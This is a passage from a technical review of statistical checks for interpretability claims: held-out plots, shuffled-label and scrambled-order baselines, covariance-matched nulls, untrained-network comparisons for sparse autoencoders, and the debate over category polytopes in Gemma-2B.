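Rios-Sialer and colleagues used 300 pairs of prompts in the probe experiment, training on 80% of the pairs (480 prompts) and testing on the rest (120 prompts). The best score therefore corresponds to one mistake in 120. With 480 points in 2,560 dimensions, a linear probe could separate the training prompts perfectly under any labelling, so a plot of those prompts along the probe's axis would prove nothing, and the evidence comes from the test prompts.

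They kept both options of a pair on the same side of the split, because the options share a question and a probe might exploit the shared text. This is good practice, although splitting the pairs would probably have lowered the score. The two options have opposite labels, so a probe that linked a question to the label of its training option would get the other option wrong. They also scaled the activations using statistics from the training prompts alone.

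A more important limit is that a random split of pairs almost certainly puts all ten kinds of contrast in the implicit dataset, such as fixing versus building, in both the training and test sets. The test therefore measures how well the probe handles new pairs from kinds of contrast it was trained on. Holding out whole kinds would be a stricter test.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran ten shuffles per layer, so the lowest p-value the formula can give for any one layer is 1/11, or about 0.09. They also picked the best of 36 layers. Neither point undermines the main result, because guessing would typically give only about 60–65% accuracy at the best of 36 layers.

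They conclude from the shuffles that the signal reflects the concept of time, but the shuffles show only that something in the activations correlates with the labels. If long-term options tend to use words such as "culture" and "capability", shuffling also breaks the link between those words and the labels, so accuracy falls to 50% whether the probe was detecting the concept or the vocabulary. Vocabulary probably plays a part, because the probe was already about 80% accurate at the first layer, where the model has had little chance to combine the words.

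Better evidence comes from a second dataset, whose options mention time explicitly, such as "Products we can ship this quarter" and "Technologies that matter in 20 years". The layer-26 probe, trained only on the implicit prompts, classified more than 95% of these correctly. Words specific to the first dataset can't explain this accuracy. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the candidate pairs for both datasets, so the long-term options in both could share a style that has nothing to do with time.

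## Does plotting held-out points solve the problem?

Plotting only held-out points removes most false clusters, because the projection is fitted without the labels of the plotted points. The plot can still mislead when the held-out points closely resemble the fitted ones, and it can't show that classes arranged in a ring have a real order.

In the simplest version, the researcher fits the map on half of the points and uses it to plot only the other half. Cross-validation keeps every point in the plot by dividing the data into several parts and placing each part with a map fitted on the others. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each part is a single point. The maps must share a coordinate system for their points to go into one plot. Maps from a circular probe already do, because the probe's targets fix where each month goes. PCA axes can flip or rotate from one fit to the next, so they need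 to be aligned first.

### Cross-validated plots of random groups

In *Cross-validated Between Group PCA Scatterplots*, Cardini and Polly (2020) tried leave-one-out cross-validation on between-group PCA. They simulated three groups of 40 specimens with 4 to 720 variables and repeated each setting 100 times. The variables were independent in some data sets and correlated as they are in vervet monkey skulls in others.

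To measure how much a plot exaggerated group differences, they ran a permutation test on the plotted positions without refitting the axes. They stress that nobody should use this as a real test, because the axes were already fitted to separate the groups. When the groups do not differ, a plot that does not exaggerate should give a significant result about 5% of the time.

| Positions tested | Significant results with 4 variables | With 60 or more variables |
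|---|---|---|
| All variables, no projection | About 5% | About 5% |
| Ordinary between-group PCA plot | 25–30% | Nearly 100% |
| Leave-one-out plot | 15–25% | 15–25% |

In the ordinary plots of independent variables, group membership accounted for more than 75% of the variance at the largest sizes. In the leave-one-out plots, that share stayed close to zero, and the groups overlapped as they should.

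The remaining false positives arise because leave-one-out positions depend on one another. If two points in the same group lie in similar directions, each helps to set the axis for the other, and both move towards their group's side. For two random groups of m points in many dimensions, the gap between the plotted averages has a variance of 4/m, in units of the within-group variance, compared with 2/m for independent points. A test with a 5% threshold would then give a false positive about 17% of the time, close to the rates that Cardini and Polly found for three groups. A single split avoids this problem because no plotted point influences any axis.

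The effect matters most when groups are small. With five points per group, the gap between two random averages has a standard deviation of 0.9, so some leave-one-out plots will show groups that barely overlap. Simulations with five points per group and 15 variables produce such plots.

Thioulouse's *Leave-one-out cross-validation for a bca* documents a program that draws the ordinary and cross-validated plots side by side and reports how much the groups overlap in each, along with a "spuriousness index". Its example with random data has 30 points, 360 variables and three groups. For those numbers, the formula from the section on random groups predicts a false gap of 8.5 standard deviations. *Overcoming the Spurious Groups Problem in Between-Group PCA* describes how to combine these plots with a test of whether the groups differ at all. Cardini and Polly also recommend reporting a p-value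 and an effect size from the full set of variables.

### Real differences look smaller

Suppose the true centres of two classes are Δ standard deviations apart, with m fitted points per class and independent noise in d dimensions. Along the line through the sample averages, the gaps are approximately

fitted gap = √(Δ² + 2d/m),

held-out gap = Δ²/√(Δ² + 2d/m).

Noise widens the fitted gap and turns the axis away from the true difference, which narrows the held-out gap. In the earlier example with Δ = 3, the fitted gap was about 9.5 and the held-out gap about 0.9. Classes that overlap in a held-out plot may therefore still have well-separated centres. The product of the two gaps is Δ², so its square root gives an estimate of the true distance.

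Cardini and Polly also simulated groups with real differences on every variable. The groups in the leave-one-out plots moved apart as they added variables, and they treat this as leftover inflation because the groups' share of the total variance hardly changed. But much of the added separation is probably real, because more variables make such groups easier to tell apart. If neighbouring groups differ by 0.14 standard deviations on each variable, which roughly matches the 3% share in one of their experiments, the groups' centres are 0.3 standard deviations apart with 4 variables and 3.8 apart with 720.

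They also caution that leave-one-out plots can distort the arrangement of the groups. When they put the three true centres on a straight line, the middle group strayed from it in the leave-one-out plots, though less than in ordinary ones. The distortion grew with the number of variables and was worse for correlated data. With a single split, one linear map places all the held-out points. A linear map keeps a straight line straight, so the group averages of the held-out points should leave the line only through sampling error.

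Cardini and Polly studied only groups of equal size and left very unequal groups for later work. In random data, a single split should also keep a small group from moving to the end of an axis, because its held-out points have the same expected position as those of the other groups.

### Can resampling make a false triangle look stable?

Critics of between-group PCA have argued that permutation tests and cross-validation can both support false clusters. They start with the earlier example of 30 random points, where every regrouping gives the same triangle but in an unrelated plane, with a first axis typically about 80 degrees from the original. A researcher who tests whether the shuffles reproduce the original axis will find that none do, so the axis looks highly significant.

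The argument against cross-validation uses a jackknife, which repeats the analysis with one point left out each time. When the researcher rotates the 30 resulting plots into alignment, the triangle has hardly changed, so the clusters look reproducible even though the groups are random. Leaving out a point lengthens two of the triangle's sides from about 7.7 to 8.0 and doesn't change the third.

Both demonstrations are correct, but neither shows that a properly run check fails. The check in the permutation example fails because it measures similarity to the original axis. The original labelling gets a perfect score on that measure by construction, so no shuffle can beat it. The size of the triangle is a fair measure because the researcher calculates it the same way for every labelling, and on that measure the original labels don't stand out from the shuffles.

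The jackknife plots show the 29 fitted points from each fit, while a held-out plot would show only the point left out. A point included in the fit lands near its own group's corner, about 4.5 units from the centre of the triangle, but the same point left out lands around the centre, with a standard deviation of about 1 on each axis, whatever its label. The triangle can therefore look stable or disappear across the same 30 fits, depending on which points the researcher plots.

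The critics are right that testing the clusters does not test the axes. In the example with Δ = 3, the classes really differ, but the fitted axis is about 72 degrees from the true direction. A researcher who used its coefficients to find the most important neurons would be guided mostly by noise. To test the axis, the researcher can split the data into two halves, fit an axis to each and measure the angle between them. Here the angle would be about 87 degrees, close to the 90 degrees expected from noise. The jackknife can't reveal this instability, because any two of its fits share 28 of the 30 points.

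### Leaks that survive a split

Holding out points protects against leakage only if those points are independent of the ones used for fitting. Suppose a data set contains 240 pairs of nearly identical prompts, and each pair is assigned a random month. The researcher fits a ring to one prompt from each pair and holds out the other. If the activations in a pair have a correlation of 0.9, the held-out points in the 2,048-dimensional example form a ring of radius 0.9 with a scatter of only 0.16. Shuffling the labels one prompt at a time destroys the ring, which would seem to show that the activations encode the month. Shuffling the labels by pair reveals the leak, because the two prompts in each pair still share a month and the ring remains.

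Tiblias and colleagues measured how similar the prompts in several data sets are, on a scale where identical texts score about 1. Their own prompts averaged 0.80 to 0.85, while the weekday and month prompts of Engels and colleagues averaged 0.96. Testing on a held-out prompt from a set that uniform gives little evidence of how the projection would handle new wording. The similarity doesn't prove a leak, however, because prompts with different labels also resemble one another.

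The solution is to hold out everything that shares a source, such as all the prompts from one template. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) compares two ways of splitting statements about mathematical objects and structures. Its probes are trained to tell true statements from false ones, and guessing would score 0.5. A probe given only word counts scored 0.58 when the test held out single instances, but 0.20 when it held out a whole structure, because word patterns that went with true statements in the other structures tended to go with false ones in the held-out structure. Probes on activations scored about 0.85 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.98 for one with 32 billion, and these scores changed by less than 0.01 between the two splits. The stricter split therefore ruled out word counts as the explanation for the activation probes'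 scores, which the looser split could not do.

Held-out points from the same kind of text also can't show whether a projection works on other kinds. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* trained some number probes on synthetic arithmetic and others on ordinary sentences. Both sets did well on new examples of the kind of text they were trained on, but only the probes trained on ordinary sentences also worked on synthetic arithmetic.

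Context can also leak labels in natural text. Sentences that end in "Sunday" may be about different topics from those that end in "Tuesday", and a random split preserves that correlation in both the training and held-out sets. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by replacing the final weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six, which gave seven versions with identical preceding text. They then subtracted the average of the seven activations to remove the context's shared contribution. Different contexts shifted the whole set of weekdays but did not rotate it around the ring.

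Preprocessing causes a leak when it uses labels from the held-out points. In the earlier example of random classes, the researcher used all 200 labels to select 50 coordinates. If the researcher then fits an axis on half of the points and plots the other half, the held-out classes are still about 2.4 standard deviations apart, because the selection used their labels. Selecting the coordinates using only the fitted half reduces the expected gap to zero.

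PCA or rescaling on the full data set uses no labels, so it can't separate random classes in this way. Thioulouse's program still repeats the preliminary analysis without each held-out point, which is good practice because it also prevents leakage from steps that do use labels.

### A held-out ring with no real order

Even a perfect split between training and held-out points leaves a harder problem. Suppose twelve classes form tight clusters whose centres are all the same distance apart, so the classes have no cyclic order. A researcher names them after the months and fits a ring in calendar order.

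A linear map W can send the twelve centres to any twelve places. A held-out point from class k is the class centre μₖ plus some individual scatter e, so it lands at

W(μₖ + e) = yₖ + We,

where yₖ is the place on the ring that the researcher chose for the class. Because the classes are real, every new point carries its class centre with it and lands near that place.

For centres a distance s apart, measured in within-class standard deviations, the shortest axis that reaches the targets has squared length

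‖w‖² = (2/s²) Σₖ yₖ² = 12/s².

Here yₖ is the target's coordinate on one axis, and the squares of the twelve coordinates sum to 6. If s is 40, the held-out points scatter around their targets with a standard deviation of about 0.09 on each axis, while neighbouring targets are 0.52 apart, so the plot shows a clean ring of twelve clusters. The formula depends on the sum of the squared coordinates but not on their order, so any other order would produce an equally clean ring.

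Comparing against shuffled labels does not expose the problem. With 50 dimensions and 100 fitted points per class, the held-out stress is about 0.01 for the real labels and about 0.7 for shuffled ones. The ring passes both the held-out and shuffled-label checks because the classes are decodable, even though the researcher invented their order.

Tiblias and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they asked models who was born in a given season. Activations for the four seasons formed four clusters, which can take any arrangement in the three dimensions they used. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, six candidate shapes, including a line, a semicircle, a circle and equidistant clusters, all had a stress between 0.0016 and 0.0025 on points left out of the fit, so a plot of any of the six would have looked almost perfect. Equidistant clusters consistently fit slightly better than the other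 shapes over 500 resamplings.

The seventh shape, a "discrete" circle, did much worse, with a stress of 0.047. This is little evidence about the model, because the target distances can't all be matched. The target places neighbouring seasons one step apart and opposite seasons two steps apart, but a square with sides of length 1 has diagonals of only 1.41. For four equally common seasons, the method's ideal shape would have a stress of about 0.057 even with no scatter.

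### Scrambling the order

To run the scrambled-order baseline, the researcher assigns whole months to random places on the ring, refits the map and calculates the held-out stress. After repeating this 999 times, they rank the calendar order among the scrambled orders by held-out stress and calculate a p-value in the same way as for shuffled labels.

When the twelve classes are equidistant, calendar order has no advantage over other orders and can take any rank among them. In a true ring, however, the twelve centres lie in a plane, and a linear map can rotate or stretch that plane but can't rearrange the months around the ring. A scrambled order therefore recovers, on average, only 2/11 (18%) of the variance of the targets.

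Real classes may lie on a ring and also differ in other ways. Suppose the months lie on a ring of radius 40 and are also 40 apart from one another in other directions. The map can use those other differences to draw the months in any order it is given. Held-out points scatter by about 0.02 around their places in calendar order and by about 0.08 in a typical scrambled order. Both plots would show a clean ring, so a researcher comparing them by eye could dismiss a real order. But the stress is clearly lower for the calendar order, and a test with 999 scrambled orders would probably give p = 0.001.

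*Structure is in the zoom* (2026) makes a related comparison in a recording of 11,311 neurons, measuring symmetry with eight direction classes in their true angular order and in 50 random orders.

A low p-value from this baseline shows that the order matters, but not that the shape closes into a ring. If the months lay on a straight line from January to December, a ring in calendar order would still fit better than most scrambled rings. If the months were equally spaced on that line, a single well-placed axis of the calendar-order ring would capture 63% of the variance in their positions, while both axes of a scrambled ring would together capture 18% on average.

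### Withholding a whole class

A stricter test is to leave out every point from one month, fit the ring on the other eleven months, and check where the missing month lands. This requires a map that has a place for labels it was not fitted on, as a circular probe does. The test doesn't work for an ordinary classifier, because it can't predict a class that was absent from its training data.

Suppose the researcher withholds April from the twelve equidistant classes. April's centre is equally far from the other eleven, so the line from their average to April is perpendicular to every difference among them. If the scatter within classes is equal in all directions, least squares gives that line no weight, and April is plotted at the average of the eleven fitted targets. Because all twelve targets sum to zero, that average is −1/11 of April's target. This puts April almost at the centre, 0.09 of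 a radius towards October.

If the months truly form a ring, the other eleven determine how the map projects the whole plane, so the held-out April lands at its predicted angle. The table compares the two cases under all four checks.

| Check | Twelve equidistant classes | True ring with little scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out points from fitted classes | On the ring | On the ring |
| Shuffled labels | Ring disappears | Ring disappears |
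| Scrambled order | Fits as well as calendar order | Fits much worse |
| Withheld class | Near the centre, slightly on the opposite side | At its predicted place |

For a mixture of the two, with a ring of radius r and additional equal distances of s, the withheld month lands at a distance from the centre of about

1 − 12/(2 + 9ρ), where ρ = 1 + 12r²/s².

When r and s are equal, this distance is 0.90. If the ring accounts for only a fifth of the variance between the class centres, the withheld month lands about halfway from the centre to the ring, but still at the correct angle. The angle is therefore a better measure than the distance from the ring. Unordered classes in real data won't be exactly equidistant, so a withheld class could land at the correct angle by luck. The researcher should withhold each of the twelve months in turn, average the errors in angle and compare that average with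 the averages from scrambled month orders.

This test can also distinguish a ring from a line. If the months are arranged along a line and are equally far apart from one another in all other directions, the withheld months land along a straight segment rather than around the circle.

Withholding whole classes is practical when there are many label values. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* tested its probes on numbers left out of their training data. The probes describe each number from 0 to 999 by its position on a set of waves, so every unseen number has a predicted place. The best probes correctly identified more than 90% of the unseen numbers in most of the layers and models tested. *H-Probes* (2026) fits probes on trees of depth 1 and 2 and finds that they transfer to trees of depth 3 and 4, which are outside the range of the training labels.

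## Which baselines are needed besides shuffled labels?

An untrained language model can pass both the held-out check and the shuffled-label control. Before training, every word in the vocabulary has its own random vector, so all prompts that mention January share the vector for "January". The months therefore behave like the twelve equidistant classes in the earlier example, which passed both checks even though they had no order.

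Shuffling the labels tests only whether labels and activations are linked, and here word identity is enough to link them. Researchers usually want to claim more. To show that training created the structure, they need a comparison with an untrained network. To show that the activations form separate groups rather than one elongated cloud, they need a comparison with data that has the same overall spread but no groups.

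### Gaussian clouds with the same covariance

A covariance-matched null replaces the activations with random Gaussian points that have the same average and the same covariance. The new cloud stretches along the same directions by the same amounts, but it has no clusters, rings or gaps. Quigley (2026), in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, gives a recipe:

1. Calculate the average activation μ and the covariance matrix Σ.
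2. Find a matrix L for which LLᵀ = Σ. Quigley first adds a millionth of the average variance to each diagonal entry of Σ, which keeps the calculation stable.
3. For each point, draw a list ε of d independent numbers from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, and set z = μ + Lε.
4. Run the whole analysis on the new points, including any clustering or search for good axes.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several times and compare the real result with the Gaussian ones.

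Quigley draws ten clouds and counts a result as structure only if it is at least about three standard deviations from the clouds' average.

This baseline matters most when the classes are computed from the data. Researchers often define classes this way, usually with k-means, which divides the points into k groups so that each point lies close to its group's average. If the labels are instead something like months, the Gaussian points have none, and assigning them at random would mostly repeat the shuffled-label control.

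Suppose we draw 1,000 points from a one-dimensional Gaussian with variance one and use k-means to split them into two groups. The split falls near the middle, so the group means are 1.6 apart and the variance within each group is 0.36. The squared distance between the means is therefore 7 times the variance within the groups. Shuffling the group labels reduces this ratio to about 0.004. The k-means groups thus look 1,750 times better separated than shuffled ones, although all the points came from a single Gaussian. With 2,000 points, they would look about 3,500 times better separated, because the means of shuffled groups move closer together as the sample grows.

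In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) found the same effect in language models. Abrahao averaged the activations that precede each token (a word or part of a word) and grouped the averages into categories with k-means. The next table shows how much better these categories were separated than shuffled ones, both for real activations and for Gaussian clouds with the same covariance.

| Tokens covered | Real activations | Covariance-matched clouds |
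|---|---|---|
| About 500 | 20–31 times | 12–25 times |
| About 25,000 | 703–865 times | 458–769 times |

The Gaussian clouds contain no language, yet their ratios reached 57–92% of the real ones. The apparent separation of several hundredfold is therefore only 1.1 to 1.75 times the null. The table also shows that the ratios grew with sample size, rising about 30-fold when the number of tokens rose about 45-fold.

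Abrahao cautions that this null is strict. Real categories that lie far apart add variance along the directions that separate them, and the matched cloud keeps that variance. The factor of 1.1 to 1.75 is therefore a lower bound on the learned structure.

The null can be strict, as a calculation for two equally large clusters shows. Their centres are 10 standard deviations apart in 51 dimensions. The matched Gaussian cloud is stretched along the line between those centres, and k-means cuts it in half. By the measure used above, the real clusters are better separated than the two halves by a factor of only 1.8. Yet the two datasets are easy to tell apart in a plot, because the real data have a gap midway between the centres, where the Gaussian cloud is densest. A researcher who wants to claim separate clusters should therefore measure how empty the space between them is, as well as how far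 apart they are.

Some measures can be shown to fail without a null baseline. An earlier version of Abrahao's work reported that the centres of ten categories had an average pairwise cosine of about −0.10, close to the −1/9 of a regular simplex. But any ten vectors that have equal length after their average is subtracted will have an average pairwise cosine of exactly −1/9. Random partitions of the same tokens scored as well or better.

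### When does the null fail to match?

The recipe works poorly when there are few points relative to the number of dimensions, because sampling error then enters twice. For example, the 200 noise points had a participation ratio of about 190, but Gaussian clouds generated from them would have a ratio of only about 98, which makes them too concentrated for a fair comparison.

Quigley checks for this by comparing the participation ratio of the clouds with that of the data. For small samples, Quigley blends Σ with the covariance of a perfectly round cloud (Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage), which can cause the opposite problem by making the null too round. A larger sample of unlabelled activations avoids both problems.

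Quigley compared 2,000 words from each of two well-known sets of 300-dimensional word embeddings with clouds of points that had matching covariance. Nearest neighbours spread out in an estimated 26 to 27 directions in the embeddings and 61 to 71 in the matched clouds, so covariance alone does not explain the low value. A second measure is lower when distances more closely resemble those in a branching tree. The embeddings scored low, which other researchers have taken as a sign of tree-like data, but the matched clouds scored almost the same.

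A null can preserve properties other than covariance, and the choice of which to preserve can reverse a conclusion. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) compares the six leading directions of different model families and reports an overlap of 0.698. Shuffling the words reduces the overlap to 0.025, and by that comparison the families look strikingly alike. A stricter null keeps the length of each word's displacement vector and randomises only its direction. It gives an overlap of 0.636, which leaves only about 9% of the original figure unexplained.

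Word frequency can have a similar effect. Abrahao found that the centres of more common categories lay closer to the overall average, with a mean rank correlation of −0.61 across 14 models. Shuffling the category labels only among tokens of similar frequency still gave a correlation of −0.44, so most of the pattern came from the frequency of individual tokens.

### What does an untrained network preserve?

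A network with random weights has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on its inputs in an orderly way. Take two inputs of equal length at an angle θ, and pass them through a wide layer of random Gaussian weights that sets negative outputs to zero. The cosine of the angle between the two outputs is then close to

[sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]/π.

This value falls steadily as θ increases, so inputs separated by smaller angles produce outputs separated by smaller angles. Perpendicular inputs, for example, produce outputs about 71 degrees apart. *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights* (2015) proves that such networks preserve enough of the geometry to recover the original data from the output.

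The same paper states that random layers shrink distances most between inputs at small angles, which would pull classes apart without any training. *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"* (2019) replies to this claim, and the formula above contradicts the claim. If the layer keeps the lengths of its inputs unchanged, it barely alters the distance between close neighbours but shrinks the squared distance between perpendicular inputs by about a third. Random layers of this kind keep already separate classes apart but don't separate them further.

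They also pass on rings. If twelve inputs are evenly spaced around a circle centred on zero, the angle between two outputs depends only on how many steps separate the inputs. PCA on the outputs therefore recovers the circle in the right order, in a plane that holds 84% of the variance. Transformers also add the output of each block of layers to its input, so the original word vectors can reach the later layers directly. A ring in a later layer may therefore have already been present in the word embeddings.

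How much category structure training adds depends on the model. Abrahao writes that untrained checkpoints show an order of magnitude less category structure than trained ones, but the paper's more detailed results vary around that figure. In the Pythia models, differences between ten categories account for about 3% of the variance before training and mostly 5–11% afterwards, roughly a two- to fourfold increase. In OLMo-2, the share rises from 0.2% to about 10%, or fiftyfold.

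In Pythia, the share peaks at 15–21% within the first thousand training steps and then falls, so a partly trained checkpoint can show more category structure than the finished model. Abrahao also describes a loading error that would invalidate this kind of baseline. Software returned the final weights for all eight requested checkpoints of one model, and the mistake was noticed only because the results were suspiciously flat across checkpoints.

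### Interpretable features in random transformers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the untrained-network baseline to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder represents each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope each dictionary entry, called a latent, stands for one concept.

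To score a latent, a language model reads text that activates the latent and writes a short explanation. The model then sees excerpts with certain words marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the marked words activate the latent. A score of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect judgement.

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each autoencoder saw 100 million tokens, had 64 times as many latents as the layer had dimensions, and used 32 of them at a time. They scored 100 latents from each autoencoder and compared five versions of every model:

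- the trained model;
- the published starting weights, before any training;
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each word's embedding.

In the largest model, the scores of the trained version and the three random versions overlapped. Only the version that received noise scored near 0.5. But in the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, so the metric is sensitive to training in some cases.

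The noise version suggests why the scores were high. In the random networks, a word has the same vector every time it appears, so a latent can respond to that one word. Latents in an untrained network responded to "trainers" or "papers", and such latents are easy to explain. In the noise version, a word gets a new vector each time, so no such latent can form.

Heap and colleagues could still tell the trained model from the random ones by counting how many different tokens activated each latent. This number increased from layer to layer in the trained model but stayed low in the random ones. They conclude that a high average score is poor evidence of learned computation, not that autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

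Some measures clearly separate trained from untrained networks. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) measures how unevenly the dictionary directions of autoencoders cover the space of activations. It compares autoencoders trained with the same recipe on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, and on a randomly initialised copy. The unevenness exceeded the minimum at all ten layers tested in the trained model, but stayed very close to it in the random copy. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it shows that a measure can pass the untrained-network baseline.

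Researchers can also randomise the method and leave the network unchanged. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones.

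One of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines is only partly random. Training can change each direction as long as its cosine with the random starting direction stays at or above 0.8, so up to 36% of its squared length can be fitted to the data. A good score from this baseline can't show that learning the directions is unnecessary. But they also tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, where three of four designs reproduced 71% of the variance while recovering only 7–9% of the features.

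### Training on scrambled text

An untrained network differs from a trained one in everything that training changes, including weight sizes and the influence of word frequency. For a closer comparison, Quigley trained word embeddings on 500 million tokens of Wikipedia, then on three copies with the words in random order. The copies preserve how often each word occurs but not its context.

The embeddings trained on scrambled text kept at most 13% of the gap in local dimension between the data and the matched clouds, so that gap depends mostly on which words occur together. The results were less clear for a measure of how much neighbouring words share the same neighbours. With one training method, the scrambled-text embeddings reproduced 91% of the excess over the null, but they did so because a few words were neighbours of very many others, a pattern absent from the original embeddings.

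Clusters also depended on context. A clustering algorithm that can leave points unassigned found several groups in embeddings trained on real text and none in those trained on scrambled text. In the widely used Word2Vec embeddings, some groups consisted of news-agency boilerplate, surnames or sports rosters rather than categories of meaning, which suggests that the format of the source documents shaped them.

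### Explanations as statistical estimates

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis had tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness, and proposes treating every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers should state which questions the explanation is meant to answer, which kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measure error. They should also report the remaining error and uncertainty, and test the result against explicit alternatives such as random networks.

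The test works like the shuffled-label control but uses random networks instead of shuffles. The p-value formula is the same, so twenty random networks are enough to reach p = 0.048. The paper tries the test on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each.

In the first task, probes had to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. Random networks can do this well because the probes used the average activation over a text, which retains a rough record of the text's words even when the word vectors are random. A probe can learn that some of those words are common in negative reviews.

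For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. Here the random networks kept the trained embeddings, which already gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the end of the network, while trained layers raised it slightly. The difference in the final layers was about 25 standard deviations, too large to be chance, but the embeddings already contained most of the location information. Because the embeddings are themselves trained, this test measures only what training adds in the later layers.

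The paper calls comparison with random networks "a low bar" because several incompatible explanations may all clear it. It recommends reporting every explanation that fits equally well instead of picking one. For a calendar ring fitted to twelve equidistant classes, the report would be that the months are distinct but the data do not support one order over another.

The paper argues that many of the improvements in methods so far, such as limits on the capacity of probes, are statistical remedies under other names. This is its answer to the possible objection that better methods will remove these failures without a new statistical framework. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to suggest hypotheses rather than test them. A scatter plot can serve that purpose without a baseline, as long as nobody presents it as a finding.

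Random rotation of the activations, one of the nulls on the paper's list, does not help with evaluating plots. It leaves all distances unchanged, so PCA, LDA and a fitted ring look the same afterwards. Rotation can, however, test claims about individual neurons.

### Matching the baseline to the claim

The remaining baseline in the table shuffles each neuron's values separately across the points. Quigley uses it alongside the covariance-matched null to test whether a result depends on correlations between coordinates.

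| Baseline | What it preserves | What it destroys | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The activations and the class sizes | Any link between labels and activations | Labels and activations are related |
| Scrambled order | The points in each class | The order of the classes | The classes have this particular order |
| Shuffling within frequency bands | Class sizes and word frequencies | Other links between labels and activations | Word frequency does not explain the result |
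| Covariance-matched null | The average and the covariance | Clusters, gaps and curves | The shape is more than a stretched cloud |
| Each neuron's values shuffled separately | The range of values of each neuron | Correlations between neurons | The result depends on how neurons vary together |
| Fully random network | The architecture and the input text | Everything learned in training | Training created the structure |
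| Random layers with trained embeddings | The learned word vectors | Everything the later layers learned | The later layers add structure |
| Training on scrambled text | Word frequencies and the training method | The contexts in which words occur | The structure comes from context |
| Method with frozen random parts | The activations and the rest of the method | Whatever the frozen parts would have learned | The score depends on what the method learned |

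## Were the polytopes reported in language models real?

In 2024, researchers reported that a language model represents categories such as "mammal" and "bird" as the corners of a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. Critics then produced the same shapes from lists of nonsense. The model does represent the categories, because words left out of the fit fall where the theory predicts. But the polytope adds almost nothing to that finding, since nearly any small set of distinct vectors forms one.

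### How did the words become corners?

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma-2B in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. The model's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, and each token has an "unembedding" vector of d = 2,048 numbers. The points in this dispute are these token vectors, not activations. To predict the next token, the model takes the inner product of its final activation with each token's vector, and a larger product makes that token more likely.

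Park and colleagues first whiten the vocabulary. If γ is a token's vector, γ̄ the average over all tokens and Σ their covariance, the whitened vector is

g = Σ^(−1/2)(γ − γ̄).

After this step, the vocabulary has a variance of one in every direction. Their theory requires this step because concepts that can vary freely, such as the language of a text and the sex of its subject, should then be at right angles to each other.

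Next, they estimate one vector for each category from a list of its words. With ḡ as the average of the listed words and C as their covariance, the category vector is

ℓ = (u·ḡ)u, where u = C⁻¹ḡ/‖C⁻¹ḡ‖.

This is close to LDA with the category as one class and the whole vocabulary, whose average is now zero, as the other. The formula also sets the length of ℓ to the average position of the listed words along u. On a scale where that length is 1, the theory predicts that every word in the category sits at 1 and every other word at 0.

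The whitening step has 125 tokens for each dimension, so it has little room to overfit. The category vectors are much easier to overfit, and labels leak into the projection when these vectors are estimated. Park and colleagues accepted lists of as few as 50 words, and they had to stabilise C with shrinkage because the dimensions greatly outnumber the words.

They applied the method to 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by kind, and reported two geometric results. The vectors for mammal, bird, fish and so on form a polytope. And a parent category is perpendicular to the step from parent to child:

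ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0.

For the pictures of animals, the researchers used lists that GPT-4 generated and they checked by hand, because WordNet's subcategories include unfamiliar ones such as "chordate". The coloured words in those pictures are the ones that determined the corners.

### Nonsense categories form the same shapes

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reran the published code on two new sets of words, both written by ChatGPT. One set covered six emotions, such as joy, sadness and anger. The other had five "nonsense" categories of roughly 100 words each, one of which began with toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus and submarine. The nonsense categories formed a neat simplex, as the animals had, and their plots showed the same apparent right angles. Joy words also looked unrelated to sadness, although the post argues that opposites should point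 in opposite directions.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues then published a longer critique, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, in the 2025 blog track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They added a proof and another test. When they replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones, the animal categories still formed polytopes with the same right angles. In the abstract, they call the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

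The formulas for random groups in between-group PCA also predict the size of these false shapes. For random lists of 100 words, each list's average lies about 4.5 standard deviations from the centre and about 6.4 from any other list's average, so a plot of the fitted words shows tight clusters at the corners.

ChatGPT's nonsense isn't fully random, since nearly all the words name concrete things. One reader of the first post instead drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary. These also formed simplices, but with corners closer to the centre than those of the animals. One would expect this difference if animal words share a direction of their own, which adds to the length that any list gets by chance.

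### Which assumptions carry the proof?

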